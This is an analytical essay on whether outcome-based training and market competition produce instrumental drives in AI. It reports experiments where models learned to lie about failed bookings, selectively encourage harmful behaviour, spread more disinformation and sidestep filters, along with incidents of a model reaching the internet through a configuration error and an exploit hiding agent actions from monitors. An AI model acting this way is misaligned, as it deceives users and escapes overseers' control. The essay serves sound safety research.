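In one scenario, a user wants to book a ticket, but the booking tool returns an error that only the model can see. Users tend to give bad ratings when they hear about the error, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another, users ask a therapy chatbot to support a harmful desire, such as taking drugs. When only 2% of users rewarded such support, the model learned to recognise them from the description of their character and encourage them, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice.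 Standard tests for flattery and toxic language barely detected the change.

Williams and colleagues wrote the simulated users so that some would reward harmful answers. The experiment therefore shows what a model learns from feedback it can exploit, not how often real people give such feedback. Most of the conversations were only one or two turns long. If drives develop mainly in long tasks, harmful behaviour should increase in longer conversations. The researchers tried up to ten turns and found no clear increase, but training was unstable at that length, so the result is weak evidence either way.

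In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to compete for an audience. They had a model write two sales pitches for a product, asked twenty simulated customers to choose between them, and trained the model on the pitch that most customers preferred. This is rejection fine-tuning in which simulated customers, rather than a program, select the outputs. They did the same with campaign statements and social media posts, using two models of about eight billion parameters each. A second method also trained the models to predict the customers' comments. GPT-4o then checked messages about new products, candidates and news stories for false or harmful content.

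| Share of messages with the problem | Qwen, before | Qwen, after | Llama, before | Llama, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresented product | 0.9% | 1.4% | 2.3% | 2.4% |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.7% | 7.0% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Populist language in campaign statements | 26.7% | 30.0% | 23.0% | 24.5% |
| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.7% | 4.0% | 7.8% | 6.6% |
| Encouragement of harmful behaviour in posts | 1.6% | 1.7% | 1.0% | 1.2% |

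The "after" columns are for rejection fine-tuning. El and Zou emphasise the relative increases, such as 57% more misrepresentation in Qwen's sales pitches, but on 1,024 products that is a rise from about nine misleading pitches to about fifteen. Simulated customers preferred the trained model's pitches only 50.08% of the time, so the sales results are weak evidence that the reward favoured lying. Qwen's social media posts are stronger evidence, because they won 55.4% of comparisons with the original model's posts and disinformation more than doubled. Llama's posts also became more popular, but they contained less disinformation than before.

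These comparisons are with the untrained models. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's earlier safety training whatever the reward, and a control group trained on randomly chosen pitches would show how much of the change comes from fine-tuning itself. The gain in appeal seems real for at least one model, because people preferred the trained Llama's pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons.

Neither experiment measured whether the models acquired resources or avoided being switched off. The models learned to influence the people who supplied the reward, and in both experiments they could do this only through a message or two. A model that managed an advertising budget for a month would have many more ways to gain influence.

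In these experiments, the two kinds of reward do seem to differ in how easily developers can fix them. A developer who finds a model cheating on a test can usually repair the test, as the control group with the tricks disabled shows, but can't change a customer in the same way. Williams and colleagues tried using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking scenario, this stopped the model from lying about successful bookings, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Mixing in ordinary safety data didn't help much either, even when it made up 75% of the training data.

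### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

The evidence suggests that models trained on rewards they can earn by cheating behave differently from models trained on rewards they can't, although the effects beyond cheating are inconsistent. The evidence for a difference between training on checkable answers and training on real-world results is much weaker. OLMo's falling rate and Qwen's growing disinformation are different measures taken on different models. One could just as easily compare Llama's falling disinformation with the sabotage in Anthropic's coding experiment and reach the opposite conclusion.

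A fair comparison would start from copies of one model and keep the tasks, tools, training method and amount of training the same. Suppose every copy writes product listings from a sheet of facts. One copy earns reward when a program confirms that the listing is complete and accurate. Another earns it when a customer buys. A third is rewarded by a program with a known flaw that lets some false listings pass. If the second and third copies both become deceptive and the first doesn't, the problem is probably that cheating is rewarded. If only the second does, the problem is specific to using customers' purchases as the reward.

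The researchers would also need to vary the length of the task. In the short version, each copy writes one listing. In the long version, each copy runs a shop for several weeks with a budget and can buy more advertising or computing power. The theoretical argument for instrumental drives depends on actions that improve an agent's later options, and writing a single listing offers none. Without the long version, the researchers might see no difference in behaviour between the rewards only because the copies had nothing to acquire.

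Even then, some copies might start with more successes to learn from than others. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) uses a similar design, with one reward for the outcome a company prefers and another for the outcome it owes. Before training, the model reached the preferred outcome in 10% of attempts and the owed outcome in 49%, so training on the second reward would begin with about five times as many successes. Researchers could reduce this difference by choosing tasks on which both rewards are about equally hard to earn at first.

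The model also needs to be tested before training. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), agents that bid against each other had deception rates above 84% before they had learned anything from the competition. A similar rate after training on sales might therefore not be an effect of the training.

The tests afterwards should record what each copy does in ordinary work. Researchers could count how often it asks for permissions it doesn't need, or carries on after being told to stop. They could also check whether it is trying to do the task or to get the reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do this, using synthetic documents to give a model contrasting beliefs. If a copy behaves differently once it believes something else earns the reward, it is probably acting for the reward.

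Some of the models needed to test this already exist. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) describes four versions of OLMo 3, each trained by reinforcement learning directly from the same base model. One was trained on maths, one on code, one on instruction following and one on general prompts, with about 105,000 prompts each. Testing them with a longer answer limit and a working second judge would show whether the fall in OLMo's rate depends on the type of task. None of the four learned from sales or any other open-world reward, so someone would still have to train a model that did.

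## Will developers use outcome-based training even where something else would do?

Even if some other method could produce superhuman AI, developers might still train on outcomes because doing so makes a slightly better product. Suppose a coding agent trained on approval finishes 80% of its jobs, and one trained on results finishes 85%. At the same price, most customers would probably buy the second. Competition could then push developers towards outcome-based training, and so bring instrumental drives back, even though superhuman AI didn't require it.

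### Why people want AI that acts

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern (2016) makes the classic case that competition favours agents. A "tool AI" gives people information and leaves the decisions to them, while an "agent AI" acts on its own and learns through reinforcement learning. Holden Karnofsky had proposed tool AI as the safer kind and used Google Maps as his example. It scores routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. Gwern argues that agents will beat tools because they are worth more money and are better at learning.

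The economic argument begins with speed, because human oversight takes up a larger share of the total time as AI gets faster. By Amdahl's law, speeding up one step of a process helps less and less as the other steps come to take most of the time. Suppose an AI needs 60 minutes for a task and a person needs 10 minutes to check it. If the AI becomes sixty times faster, the total falls from 70 minutes to 11, and checking takes ten of those. Removing the person would then make the process eleven times as fast, whereas before the speedup it would have made it only about 1.2 times as fast.

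The overseer may also stop catching mistakes. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of engines, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the engine to check for blunders. Gwern writes that by around 2007, human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided games. People also mostly want results rather than advice, as when a driver asks for directions in order to reach a destination. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters could slow the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to remain.

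All of this explains why developers would let an AI act, but not why they would train it on outcomes, because a fairly simple program can connect a pure imitator to a browser or a terminal. Gwern's example of YouTube comes closer to showing that they would. YouTube had recommended videos by predicting what a user would watch next, then switched to a reinforcement learning method that takes later effects into account. In a 2019 talk, its lead author called it the largest single launch improvement in two years and said it could lead users "toward a different state". Prediction already worked, but YouTube chose an open-world reward because it worked better.

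### Does acting make a better learner?

Gwern offers a "trivial proof" that agents are at least as intelligent as tools. An agent can always choose not to act, so it can do anything a tool can, and more where acting helps. This holds for the best possible agent and the best possible tool, but real developers have limited budgets, and an agent has to use some of its training to learn when acting is useless. Gwern concedes that agents are harder to build and can need much more computing power, but expects them to outperform tools eventually.

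The better argument is that an agent can choose its data. Suppose a system has to find the point on a line where the labels change from "no" to "yes", to within a thousandth of the line's length. With labels at random points, it needs roughly 1,000 of them. If it picks each point itself, it can halve the remaining interval every time and needs about ten. On toy problems like this, choosing the points reduces the number of labels needed for an error of ε from roughly 1/ε to roughly log(1/ε).

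Gwern thinks the difference is even larger for skills that take many steps. A dataset of random robot arm movements would probably contain no successful grips, because a grip takes a long and precise sequence of movements. A robot that can try its best guess, see what happens and try again will learn to grip. Human data also has gaps. Go networks trained only on human games can have serious trouble with a "ladder", a chase across the board that is usually so bad for one side that people don't play it out.

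Not all of this requires rewarding outcomes in the world. A system can choose data by how much it expects to learn, as Bengio and colleagues propose for Scientist AI. Many of the useful "actions" Gwern lists happen inside the network, such as deciding which parts of an input to attend to, and base models learn to do this from next-token prediction alone. If attention counts as an action, agency helps with nearly everything, but we learn nothing from that about instrumental drives. tailcalled's very broad use of "consequentialism" has the same problem. The robot arm is a stronger example, because the learner needs to know whether the grip worked.

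Gwern's forecast has done well on agents and less well on where intelligence comes from. Developers did turn their models into agents, but the models first got most of their knowledge from a fixed set of texts that they had no part in choosing, which is about as tool-like as training gets. The essay, which Gwern has kept updating, allows for this by calling reinforcement learning "a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch" but the least bad way to learn to control something complex. This fits what developers ended up doing, which was to pretrain models first and use reinforcement learning afterwards.

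### Services that finish

Eric Drexler thinks people can get what they want from AI without making agents central to it. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) starts from how people produce AI systems and what the systems do, instead of imagining a single mind with goals. He calls his model comprehensive AI services. LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service as something that delivers bounded results for some task with bounded resources in bounded time. A drug company could use one service to propose molecules, another to predict which are toxic and a third to design the trial, and each would stop when it had delivered its results.

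AI research would become a set of services too. Shah (2019), in a summary also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, explains that advances in AI could then help produce further advances, taking AI past human ability before anyone built a single general agent. Drexler doesn't deny that people will build agents, but he calls them a class of products "rather than a natural or necessary engine of progress", in a passage quoted in the EA Forum's *Comprehensive AI Services*.

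Short, bounded tasks give an agent little time to benefit from extra resources, so they weaken premise 3 even if the developer rewards results. Drexler's model is therefore an alternative to open-ended agents more than to outcome-based training. A company could train all its services on checked answers in a sealed sandbox and still follow his model.

The case for bounded services is weakest where customers want work that has no natural end. "Run my shop" and "make me as much money as you can" are not bounded tasks in the way that "translate this contract" is. A customer could buy bounded services and coordinate them personally, but by Amdahl's law the customer's own part of the work would then limit how fast the whole job gets done. Somebody will offer a service that does the coordinating, and that service looks a lot like an agent.

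A few general models now write code, translate and answer medical questions, which counts against the idea of many specialised systems. DeepSeek did train more than ten specialists for its V4 model, but it then distilled them into one. Drexler's account of research has held up better. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's leaders believe AI systems may do a significant fraction of the company's research by March 2028, "in tandem with our own researchers", with people deciding what is worth doing. That is closer to a set of research services under human direction than to one agent improving itself, though nobody knows how long people will keep that role.

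### What developers pay to keep

OpenAI faced a version of this choice with a model trained for long tasks, described in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026). Such models can solve difficult, open-ended problems, but their persistence also gives them more opportunities to do things nobody wants. When employees began using this one, it failed in ways the company's tests hadn't caught, and OpenAI paused access. Rather than go back to shorter tasks, the company built new tests, added monitoring of the model's whole course of action, and restored limited access.

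The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the company's expanded monitoring system uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. The system covers all training and evaluation with tools for models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol, as well as all use of Astra. OpenAI evidently thinks that tool-using models are worth the extra computing power. The figure doesn't show how much of their value comes from rewarding outcomes, since a model trained on approval would also use tools and probably need monitoring.

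Outside observers expect the pressure to grow. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, another page that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, attributes the move to agents to business sense and user demand. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, TheZvi predicts that companies that design their products to keep a human in the loop will face "dramatic competitive pressures" to compromise, and that users will try to undo the restrictions. Both sources are critical of the AI companies, but on this point they mostly repeat Gwern's economic argument.

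Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, generally trail the best closed models. Even if that lag is only a few months, it doesn't show how far a developer would fall behind by giving up outcome-based training. Open-weight developers use reinforcement learning too, as DeepSeek did for V4, and some also train on the outputs of stronger models. Their lag reflects having less money, fewer chips or a later start. To measure the effect of giving up outcome-based training, someone would have to build a frontier model without it.

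### The pauses of 2026

If competition decided everything, no leading company would ever stop a training run voluntarily. In 2026 two of them did.

OpenAI's first pause came after the attack on Hugging Face in July. The company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment while it hardened its training environments. It held back some larger runs for longer. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the large frontier run restarted on 28 August under new security requirements, and some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September.

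The next pause came the same month, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments, and they found several ways out, including some that reached the live internet. The company fixed what they found and resumed reinforcement learning on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began (The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*).

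Anthropic's position shifted over the summer. In mid-August, when both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, it said that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). By the end of the month, Anthropic had disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments. It later delayed the pretraining of new frontier models by six weeks and said that this was unrelated to any security incident, according to a TechCrunch report cited in InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Pretraining is the stage of least concern under the training-source view, so the delay slows progress in general without moving the company away from outcome-based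 training.

These pauses are evidence against the simplest version of premise 4. OpenAI says that its September pause came "at a real competitive cost", and in November it was still holding back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. But the companies lost only weeks, and OpenAI then resumed reinforcement learning with better containment rather than switching to a different way of training.

OpenAI writes in *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) that it now considers it responsible to train frontier models with no live internet access. This change bears on instrumental drives because it removes a lot of what a model could otherwise practise acquiring. It also rules out rewards that depend on live websites during a run, although a developer could still simulate customers or collect user ratings separately.

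OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, also proposes that developers have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. Several senior managers would review it and each could veto the run, and their performance reviews would take safety into account (杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*). These managers would still work for the company that wants the model. If nobody responded to a high-priority alert in time, the run would pause automatically. By November OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and that its new requirements were slowing its releases.

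### Two developers and two methods

A simple example illustrates when such restraint can last. Two developers, A and B, share a market worth 100 a year. Each can use a safer training method or a slightly stronger one that rewards outcomes. If both use the same method, they split the market evenly. If only one uses the stronger method, that developer takes 10 from the other. Using the stronger method costs an extra 4 a year for containment, monitoring and delays.

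| | B uses the safer method | B uses the stronger method |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses the safer method** | A gets 50, B gets 50 | A gets 40, B gets 56 |
| **A uses the stronger method** | A gets 56, B gets 40 | A gets 46, B gets 46 |

The two developers are in a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever B does, A gets 6 more by using outcome-based training, and the same is true for B. So both use it and get 46 each, though they would get 50 each if both used the safer method.

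The result depends on how much a developer gains from its rival by using the stronger method. If it gained only 3, the stronger method wouldn't be worth the extra 4, and both developers would choose the safer one. The gain depends on how many customers move, which can be a lot even when the difference in quality is small, because switching to another model is often easy.

Raising the cost of the stronger method can also get developers to switch to the safer one, provided the cost rises for all of them. *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, in The Indian Express, points out that OpenAI's guidelines cover only reinforcement learning. The guidelines therefore make reinforcement learning more expensive relative to other methods. If they raised A's extra cost from 4 to 11, A would switch to the safer method. But if B hadn't adopted the guidelines, B would keep using the stronger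 method and get 56, while A would get 40.

Liability can make developers pay for harm to people the table leaves out. Suppose the stronger method adds a 1% chance each year of an accident that does 2,000 of damage to others, for an average of 20 a year. If the developer had to pay for all of it, the method would cost 24 and gain 10. Having to pay more than 30% of the damage would be enough to change the developer's choice. However, a company worth 500 can't lose more than 500. Its expected payment is then at most 5 a year, which brings the method's total extra cost to 9, still less than the 10 it gains. Liability is therefore the weakest deterrent for the most damaging accidents, unless the law also requires developers to carry enough insurance.

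The developers could instead agree to use the safer method. A developer gains 6 by breaking the agreement, so if inspectors catch half of all violations, the fine has to exceed 12. If they catch one in ten, it has to exceed 60. An agreement can also survive without fines if a violation ends it, because each developer then loses 4 in every later year. This deters a company that expects to compete for decades, but not one that expects the race to be settled within a year, since it would gain 6 now and lose at most 4.

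Developers may also care about more than money. Suppose each puts a value of 8 on a world in which neither uses the riskier method. If both choose the safer method, each now gets 58, which is more than the 56 from switching to the riskier method alone. But if A expects B to use the riskier method, A still prefers to use it too, because that gives A 46 instead of 40. In this version, no fine is needed to keep both developers on the safer method, as long as each is sure the other will choose it.

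In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and wrote that they would rather never build it than give up human control. The company also says it is making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). It is easy for a company to say this, though OpenAI did accept the disadvantages of the September pause. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

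The choice of measure could even push developers towards outcome-based training. OpenAI favours perplexity, the measure of text prediction behind the BrainBench results, together with other evaluations. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that the scores are hard to compare between companies and miss gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, InfoCom reports. Pretraining directly lowers perplexity, while reinforcement learning optimises for something else. A limit on perplexity alone would therefore restrict imitation but not outcome-based training, and developers that reached the limit would have a new reason to do more outcome-based training.

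To verify an agreement about the training method itself, inspectors would have to see the code that computes rewards and the records of training runs. Companies have begun to let outsiders see some of their internal systems. In a pilot review in 2026, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research found an exploit that OpenAI's agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes by October, when The Straits Times reported on the review (*OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026).
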